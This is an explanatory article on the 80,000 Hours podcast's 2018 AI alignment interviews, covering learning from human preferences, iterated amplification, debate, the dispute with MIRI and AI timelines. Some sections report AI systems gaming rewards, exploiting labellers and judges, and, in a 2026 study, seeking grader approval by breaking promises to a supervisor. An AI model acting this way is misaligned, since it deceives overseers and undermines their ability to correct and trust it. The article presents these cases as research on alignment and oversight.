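# The 80,000 Hours Podcast's 2018 interviews on AI: Paul Christiano, Allan Dafoe, Jan Leike, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler

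## What were these interviews, and what research lay behind them?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a series of long interviews about large global problems and the careers that might help solve them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a non-profit that advises people on how to do the most good with their working lives (the name is a rough count of the hours in a career). The organisation began in Oxford in 2011 and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others as much as possible.

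In 2018 the podcast published four interviews about making advanced AI safe. Three deal mainly with alignment, which the guest Paul Christiano defined as building AI systems that are trying to do what people want them to do. The fourth, with Allan Dafoe, is about AI governance, the study and design of the institutions, laws and agreements that steer how people develop and use AI.

Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, hosted all four interviews, and Keiran Harris produced them. Wiblin typically asks what the guest does and why it matters, presses them on the substance, and then asks how a listener could get into the same work. Each episode comes with a full transcript and a reading list. The interviews suit listeners who want some detail, and Wiblin told those with little interest in machine learning that they could skip the Leike episode.

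| Episode | Guest | Date (2018) | Length | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Jan Leike | 16 March | 45 min | Research scientist at DeepMind; research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| 31 | Allan Dafoe | 18 May | 48 min | Assistant professor of political science at Yale; co-director of the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 44 | Paul Christiano | 2 October | 3 hr 52 min | Researcher at OpenAI |
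| 47 | Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler | 2 November | 2 hr 5 min | Research software engineer at Google Brain (Olsson); research engineer on OpenAI's safety team (Ziegler) |

The interviews vary considerably in length, and 80,000 Hours (2018) billed the Christiano conversation, recorded in two sessions, as its longest so far. The positions listed for Dafoe in the table come from the original show notes. The transcript page, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), now gives a different title for him in square brackets, apparently a later edit.

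Wiblin introduced Leike's episode as partly a response to *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview with Amodei, who then worked on safety at OpenAI alongside Christiano. In it, Amodei described a paper, then about three weeks old, on which OpenAI and DeepMind had collaborated. Christiano and Leike were two of its six authors. Ziegler was not an author, but when he joined OpenAI in 2018 his job was to extend the paper's idea. Much of what these three guests say about alignment is hard to follow without knowing the paper.

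### Learning a goal from comparisons

The paper concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system (the agent) by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In chess or Go, a short program can work out the reward by checking who has won. Most things people want are harder to specify, and a reward that is slightly wrong can lead to very bad behavior. Amodei's example was a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon full of targets and circled there without ever finishing the race, behavior he called reward hacking.

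Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did without the hand-written score. Their system runs three processes at once:

1. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
2. A reward model, which is a neural network trained on human judgements to predict how people would score a behaviour, learns from those choices. (Leike calls it the reward predictor.)
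3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The reward model assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. Write R_A for the sum over clip A and R_B for the sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

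Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Then e³ is about 20.1, e² is about 7.4, and 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) is roughly 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same answer. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and in the second case training narrows the gap between the two sums. The working version also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

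In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. The training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, and Leike and Ziegler both said that writing one is tricky. The evidence of success is video, because there was no score to check the agent against.

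For a stricter test, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that did have a score and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though each result with real human feedback rests on a single run. The method worked less well on Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The method was cheap. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

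### When the reward model is wrong

When Wiblin asked how such a system could still fail, Leike described what happened when people stopped giving feedback partway through (Wiblin and Harris, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, 2018). The agent went on learning, and its behaviour moved into situations that the reward model had never seen. This is distribution shift, a change in the situations a trained system meets, which can make its learned judgements unreliable. The reward model kept assigning rewards as before instead of indicating low confidence. Many of those rewards were wrong, and the agent learned strange behaviour that scored well.

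In the 2017 paper, for example, when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training on the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Wiblin wondered whether the system could instead detect when it was scoring unfamiliar behaviour. Leike thought anomaly detection was worth trying, but his team had not tried it and he was unsure how well it would scale.

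In Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), Ziegler splits the safety problem into giving a system the right objective and making sure it pursues that objective robustly. Olsson worked on the second of these at Google Brain, where her team studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to cause a mistake. For example, if someone changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, an image classifier may give it a completely different label.

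Leike was surprised that an attacker does not need access to the system. The attacker can train a separate network on the same data and find an alteration that fools it, and the same alteration will often fool the original. Olsson thought it very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real-world system by nudging every pixel, and called the setting a "toy problem" for sharpening ideas. But the examples convinced her that classifiers were not learning the concepts people hoped they would. A reward model is also a neural network, and the agent's training amounts to a long search for whatever the reward model scores highly, so such weaknesses matter even if nobody is attacking.

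### From backflips to chatbots

By November 2018 Ziegler's team was applying the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages to continue text. Labellers picked the best of four possible outputs, and the reward model learned from their choices through the same formula, with four terms in the denominator instead of two.

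They added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If r is the reward model's score for a text, the training reward is

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a text that has become ten times more probable loses about 0.23. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of writing on which the reward model's scores mean something. Without it, training for cheerful prose produced cheerful gibberish.

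Matching a style took little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Ongoing feedback during training made no difference on these style tasks, contrary to the Pong result. It did help with summaries, where labellers favoured the model trained with it in roughly two-thirds of comparisons.

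After 60,000 comparisons, the summarisation model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, while skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They also slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Copying keeps a summary accurate, which may explain these preferences, but Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that hurried labellers were checking for copied text because it is quick to spot. If so, the reward model had correctly learned what the labellers rewarded, but this wasn't what the researchers wanted. Agreement on the best option was also low. Two of the researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller about 40%,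 compared with 25% by chance.

An accident during the project showed that training optimises the reward as coded, even when the code is wrong. A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the model learned to produce whatever labellers rated worst, while still writing fluently. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the researchers, who were asleep during the training, woke to find the model producing only that.

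Ziegler and colleagues named dialogue as a natural next use, since judging whether a conversation is good requires asking the person in it. They also thought language was necessary for amplification and debate, Christiano's proposals for supervising systems more capable than their overseers. In 2020 OpenAI researchers, including Ziegler and Christiano, returned to summaries and used the method to produce much better ones. In 2022 a larger group that included Leike and Christiano used it to make GPT-3 follow written instructions, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year. Some developers have since replaced the human judge with a language model. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the model reads a conversation and two possible replies, then answers A or B according to which better fits a stated principle, much as people chose between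 two video clips in the 2017 work.

### Learning to please the grader

The smart copier exploited its labellers without any concept of a labeller. More capable models can reason about how their work will be scored, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test script or a monitor. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about what the grader rewards and answers 4.

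A hand-picked transcript is weak evidence that a model seeks reward. Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. Any consistent difference between the copies that favours what the grader rewards is a measure of reward-seeking.

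One test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then set a task that needed the tool. The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates of broken promises at two points in a training run for OpenAI's o3:

| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
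|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Tests of coding style, which had no moral stakes, showed the same upward trend on average, though its strength varied by test. The influence of other authorities, such as users, changed much less. To check the method, the researchers measured a separate model before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

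These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product that OpenAI released. The run was also meant to build capabilities, so it was not learning from human preferences in the 2017 sense. Højmark and colleagues cite a sign of the same tendency in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour.

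Leike's remedy for situations that a reward model cannot score reliably was to keep asking people for comparisons. Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training data will be enough to prevent reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns as much as one that does what its developers intend, so training does not penalise it.

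## How did Christiano propose to supervise AI smarter than people?

Learning from comparisons works only if a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. Christiano asked Wiblin to imagine an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no human can follow. People could approve the design and see what happens, or reject whatever they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do for them. They could also reward the AI for a measurable result, such as a company's profit, however it was achieved, but Christiano had serious safety concerns about that.

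Christiano thought most alignment techniques implicitly assumed an overseer at least as capable as the AI. The overseer is the person, or the group of people and AI systems, that judges an AI's behaviour during training. He therefore split the problem into training an aligned AI given an overseer smarter than it is, and producing that overseer. His two proposals, iterated amplification and debate, both use AI to help people evaluate AI.

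### Prosaic AI

Christiano designed these proposals for what he called prosaic AI, which is powerful AI built by scaling up known machine-learning methods, without any new insight into intelligence. Developers choose a broad class of models and an objective, then use gradient descent to adjust a model in many small steps that improve its score. An alignment researcher can ignore most of the details inside the model and treat it as a black box that gets better at whatever people score highly.

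He did not claim that AI would necessarily arrive this way, but assuming it would gave researchers something concrete to work on. Gradient descent would probably be one ingredient of powerful AI even if there were others. If existing methods were enough, people would have little time to prepare, so early work would matter most in that case.

Some sceptics thought existing methods would not go far. The large language models of 2026 have weakened that objection, since they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. Others thought the methods might well produce powerful AI but that nobody could make it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was among the strongest proponents of this view.

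### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, copies of the current AI help a human oversee the training of a slightly stronger one:

1. A person trains a weak AI whose behaviour they can judge unaided.
2. As the AI's abilities approach the person's, the person uses several copies of it as assistants. Together they form the overseer.
3. The overseer scores the AI's behaviour, and training changes the AI slightly so that it scores higher.
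4. Copies of the improved AI replace the old assistants, and the cycle repeats.

By the end the human does very little, and the overseer is mostly copies of the AI.

Christiano proposed that a team could supervise an AI smarter than any of its members. He compared this to 20 people overseeing one person who is very slightly smarter, "one gradient step" ahead. If the AI thinks for two seconds before acting, each of the 20 copies of the AI overseeing it can also think for two seconds about whether the action was good. They break that question into easier ones and share them out. The team has to judge better than the AI does, because training cannot teach the AI to make better decisions than the team would.

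*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* gives a compact definition of the simplest version, published in 2020. Amp(M) is a person answering a question with access to a model M, and each new model learns to imitate the person helped by the previous one:

$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

Suppose the first model can answer only simple questions, and a person can always build a harder answer out of ten easier ones. The second model learns to produce in one step an answer that took ten simple ones, the third an answer that took 100, and the fourth an answer that took 1,000. This assumes that the imitation is accurate and that the questions can be split into easier ones.

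Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, showed that a system could learn complex behaviour this way, with no outside reward, on algorithmic tasks, which divide neatly. Ought, a non-profit on whose board Christiano sat, explored messier tasks by studying how groups of people could solve a problem when each saw only a small piece of it. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) notes that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI to split them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

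Besides scoring the AI's behaviour, the team must make sure that the AI behaves well in situations that were not in its training. Christiano said nobody yet understood this problem well. The team could invent situations designed to make the AI misbehave, ideally ones the AI cannot distinguish from real ones, and train it on those too. The team could also use interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, to find and penalise reasoning that would lead to trouble. Researchers were still developing such techniques in 2018.

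### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human picks as the winner the system that said the most true and useful things. The systems choose their own answers, and both can give the same one. After training, users need only the answers and can skip the debates.

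"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement might have changed the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change it again.

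If there are ten possible replies at each of six moves, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible lines of argument, but the judge reads only one line of six statements. Proving that Alice can win whatever Bob says would take 1,000 lines, to cover all ten of Bob's options at each of his three turns. The one line the judge reads is good evidence about the rest only if Bob chose his strongest objections. If he misses the one objection that would have exposed a false answer, Alice wins and the training rewards her for it. Even with perfect play, the best way to win might be to say something false that the judge finds appealing. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

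They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Replace the human with a program H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI supplies evidence for H to check, H can handle those in NP. In a debate, Alice can establish a statement q when

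$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

That is, she has an opening x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until H decides in her favour. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

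Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

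The theorem limits the judge's computation but not the debaters'. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with protocols where an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. The debaters' objective also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a responder that tries to minimise its losses in the worst case, which is that the proposer is right every round and the responder loses whatever it says. Every strategy is then optimal, including never pointing out a mistake, so the debates give no useful guarantee. In the same example, debates made few mistakes when the debaters instead minimised regret, the gap between how well they did and how well they could have done.

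### The digit experiment

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. As the judge, Irving and colleagues used a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. The two players could see the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge then chose between the two digits.

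| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change its story | Honest player wins, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, an honest win meant beating all nine possible lies about the image, so the improvement does not come merely from giving the judge two options instead of ten. Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit in advance. But neither player could lie about a pixel, and both chose moves by searching through thousands of continuations against the actual judge. The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage in a game like this, though it provides little evidence about whether people can follow an argument.

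### Can people judge the debates?

Christiano was most worried about whether debate favours truth at all, even setting human biases aside. He imagined a smart, well-trained judge who knows no calculus and must decide between two quantum physicists who disagree about an experiment on a particle accelerator. The judge could not learn the physics during the debate. Christiano could imagine debate working in such a case, but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect", and he didn't think society had a good record of bridging such large gaps in expertise.

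Christiano hoped that judges above some threshold of ability could work up from easy questions to harder ones. A judge's quick guess is somewhat reliable on easy questions. A short debate that ends in a quick guess should be reliable on slightly harder ones, and a longer debate can end in a short debate about who won. He did not know whether such a threshold exists, or whether people are above it.

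Wiblin asked how useful it would be to raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% or 80%. Christiano answered that a judge who is wrong 40% of the time at random would be fine, because the errors average out. Honest debaters would still win more often than dishonest ones, and a majority vote of 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time. He cared about systematic errors. A judge who is right 95% of the time but always falls for one kind of bad argument is more dangerous, since training will tend to teach debaters to use that argument.

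*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this sort. In its AI debates about detective stories, one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: framing the case early, relying on fallacies, adding jargon or going on at length. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. It also used only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average trick may have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to exploit human judges, and such training might produce more effective tricks.

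Debate can still help people who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The test was also much easier than the one in Christiano's example of the physicists, because the questions were more about facts people hadn't heard of than ideas they couldn't grasp.

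### Using AI as the judge

Human judgements are expensive, so much recent work uses a weaker AI as the judge. The results vary by model. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop was not quite statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with hearing the proposer alone, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's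 claims. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, which fits poorly with the theory, because it relies on long exchanges to let a weak judge settle hard questions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and trained a model through debate. The model solved mathematics problems and also learned to criticise its own solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the team's employer, had already written in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that they were more hopeful about debate than about learning to control how models generalise.

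| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak later in training when there was a critic. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to fool the judge.

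When Kenton and colleagues let critics write as much as they liked, the critics wrote more and more and won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. They also found that an extra round of debate could make up for a weaker judge, so later rounds may help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found when they tested models without training them.

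The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but all four games did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. If that pattern holds, it gives some support to Christiano's plan to keep the overseer only one step behind the system it oversees.

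### Objections and the dispute with MIRI

Some critics thought that amplification assumed what it was supposed to deliver. They said that anyone who could arrange 20 AIs into a team that is both aligned and smarter than its members would already have solved alignment and wouldn't need the rest of the scheme. MIRI had a similar worry, that all the "magic" happens when the team combines its judgements. Christiano considered it an open question whether such a team was possible, and wanted people to investigate it through theory and experiments with human groups. By August 2019, he was describing mostly preparatory work, such as scaling up language models so that the experiments would be possible (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*). In *AMA*, a later online question-and-answer session, he explained that he left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual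 and theoretical work.

MIRI's other worry was that, even with a perfect objective, training might produce an AI that pursues a different goal and behaves well only in the situations it was trained on. Evolution similarly selected humans for having offspring, but humans care about many other things. Christiano agreed that the problem was real and looked very hard, but saw no fundamental reason why it should be impossible to solve. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately search for situations in which an AI would fail and train on them. He also thought that "be really helpful and don't kill everyone" might be an easier goal to instil than an exact notion of what is good for humanity. In the 2019 interview he said he had moved towards this view, having once believed that an AI would need to understand exactly what people want over the very long term.

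MIRI doubted that people could keep correcting systems much faster and smarter than themselves. Christiano expected earlier AI systems to do most of the correcting, with human judgement as the original standard. This leaves open whether each generation stays aligned. Højmark and colleagues studied models that acted on what they believed their grader would reward. These models are a modest example of what MIRI feared, because their good scores did not show what they were aiming at. The example doesn't settle whether better training can fix the problem.

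Because MIRI was pessimistic, it worked on more basic questions, such as how an agent should make decisions and what it means for something in the physical world to be an agent. Christiano supported this research, though he would have chosen different problems. He saw a 50–60% chance that hindsight would clearly vindicate him over MIRI, and a 10–20% chance of the reverse. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports another disagreement. Christiano saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism, and he thought people's lack of concern at the time did not mean they would stay unconcerned as powerful AI got closer.

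Other critics thought these methods were unnecessary. They argued that alignment might be easy, or that people might need only an AI capable of one "pivotal act" that greatly improved the situation, which might not require superhuman abilities. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that the optimists were right. But he argued that even a 50% chance that the problem was easy would only halve the value of working on it, and that if it was very hard, people needed to find out early enough to coordinate on a different response.

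### Leike's plan to automate the research

In 2023 Leike, by then at OpenAI, returned to the podcast with a plan that applied similar reasoning to alignment research. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led a new Superalignment team that aimed to solve alignment within four years. They wanted to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that they could trust it, and then have many copies do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Leike thought the plan was likely to succeed, though people would still have to tell good alignment research from research that only looked good.

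OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, so the plan was never properly tested. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic to keep working on the same problems.

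## How soon did Christiano and Dafoe expect powerful AI, and what dangers did they see?

Leike's team gave itself four years to solve alignment. Whether that deadline was generous depends on when powerful AI arrives. In 2018, Wiblin had asked both Christiano and Dafoe when they expected it.

Christiano put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within 10 years and 35% within 20. He knew that most people would find this incredibly soon, but he placed his estimates somewhere in the middle of those held by the people whose thinking he most respected. He also said he hadn't done the kind of analysis that should make anyone defer to him.

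Dafoe gave no estimate of his own, saying "basically, we don't know". He then cited a survey he had helped to run, which put the chance of machines being better than humans at every task at roughly 10% within 10 years and 30% within 25. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded.

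Dafoe warned that experts at building AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it, and the survey answers support his warning. Most respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their average forecast reached a 50% chance after 45 years. Others answered nearly the same question about every occupation, and their average reached 50% only after 122 years. Christiano's event is closer to the question about occupations, for which respondents gave a 10% chance within 20 years, compared with his 35%.

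Christiano gave Patel new estimates in 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Patel asked about AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Christiano took this to mean using about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He put the chance of such AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He thought AI would probably have to be doing human jobs by about 2027 to meet the earlier date, so his view had moved little since 2018. But he had not revisited the numbers for months. When he reasoned aloud, he got something like 60% by 2040, and he didn't know which figure he would endorse.

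The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much shorter timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

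| Forecaster and year | Event | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% within 9 years | 50% within 45 years |
| The same survey, other question | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% within 20 years | 50% within 122 years |
| Christiano, 2018 | Human labour is obsolete | 15% within 10 years | 35% within 20 years |
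| Christiano, 2023 | AI could build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030 | 40% by 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | None given |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the events differ: "human labour" includes plumbing and nursing, but white-collar work does not. Even so, the lowest figure in the last row is more than double Christiano's 15%, for a date about ten months earlier. His first window closes in October 2028, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 15% was a good estimate. The survey's nine-year mark passed in 2025 without machines that beat people at everything, but that outcome was 90% likely if its 10% estimate was right.

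The contrast is greatest for AI research itself. In 2016 the respondents expected automating an AI researcher's job to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had been undergraduates. In 2025, Dafoe thought this pattern might reflect a tendency to see one's own job as special, though he also saw a case that improving AI would be the last task to be automated.

Forecasts have changed quickly in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The big change came in November, mainly because of one report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its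 historical rate, mostly because of AI, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4%. This is a good reason to change a forecast and to expect further changes.

### A "slow" takeoff of two years

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from economically important to able to do nearly all human work. Many people who worried about alignment expected this to take days, weeks or months. Christiano argued that takeoff would be "slow", taking something like two years. He agreed with them that progress would be explosive by the time AI reached human level, but disagreed about how much the world would have changed before then.

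Christiano thought that before people can make a great version of something, they can almost always make a much worse one. People had slow computers before fast ones, and weak, unreliable explosives before powerful ones. The pattern is most dependable for things people are trying hard to improve. The number of books in the world once jumped because nobody had been trying to maximise it, whereas the speed of communication did not. Companies try very hard to make AI useful, so he expected a long run of mediocre but valuable systems. Nuclear weapons were the best counterexample he knew, but he thought there had been much better reasons to expect a jump there than anyone had given for AI.

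Some of his opponents pointed to evolution, since humans built a civilisation and other primates did not. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation. That ability appeared late, as a by-product of others, while developers who train AI to reason should see a cruder version of it much earlier. Other opponents imagined AI as a person who makes occasional mistakes and suddenly becomes useful once they are rare enough. He thought this conclusion came from the analogy, because real AI systems are not like people with slight faults.

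The argument for a fast takeoff that he took most seriously was that AI might simply improve quickly. If every three months AI became equivalent to an animal with a brain twice as large, a tenfold increase would take about ten months. He roughly estimated that a factor of ten separates a crow from a primate. A developer that kept its work secret for most of a year could therefore end up far ahead of everyone else without any sudden leap.

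The speed of takeoff affects whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Christiano gave that perhaps a 1/4 chance, where others might say 2/3, and he didn't consider either a confident estimate. In a slow takeoff, the first human-level AI would arrive in a world already full of systems nearly as good. It couldn't take over every vulnerable computer, for instance, because much dumber AIs would already have done so.

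A slow takeoff makes alignment harder in one way, because developers can't restrict AI to a few tasks that are easy to specify. They have to make it safe for whatever uses people want, while keeping it competitive with other AI. But they can also learn from failures. Christiano compared this to pushing a new button every day, where a mistake causes a very bad day but doesn't end the world until about the 60th button.

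Events in 2026 fit his picture fairly well so far. If METR's estimate is right, AI that cannot yet replace the best researchers is already speeding up their work considerably. Kokotajlo and colleagues also said that coding agents had rapidly become much more useful and popular by April. If that was the start of AI's large economic impact, and AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, the transition will have taken about two years. Neither condition is certain, and automating physical work could take longer.

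### Could the training computers run millions of copies?

Dafoe had his own reasons to think change could be abrupt. He noted that AI was far below human level at the Atari game Frostbite from 2013 to mid-2015. Someone extrapolating from those results might have guessed it would catch up between 2050 and 2100, but it passed human level within a year. He also thought researchers might have missed some simple algorithmic improvements, which an AI researcher could then find quickly.

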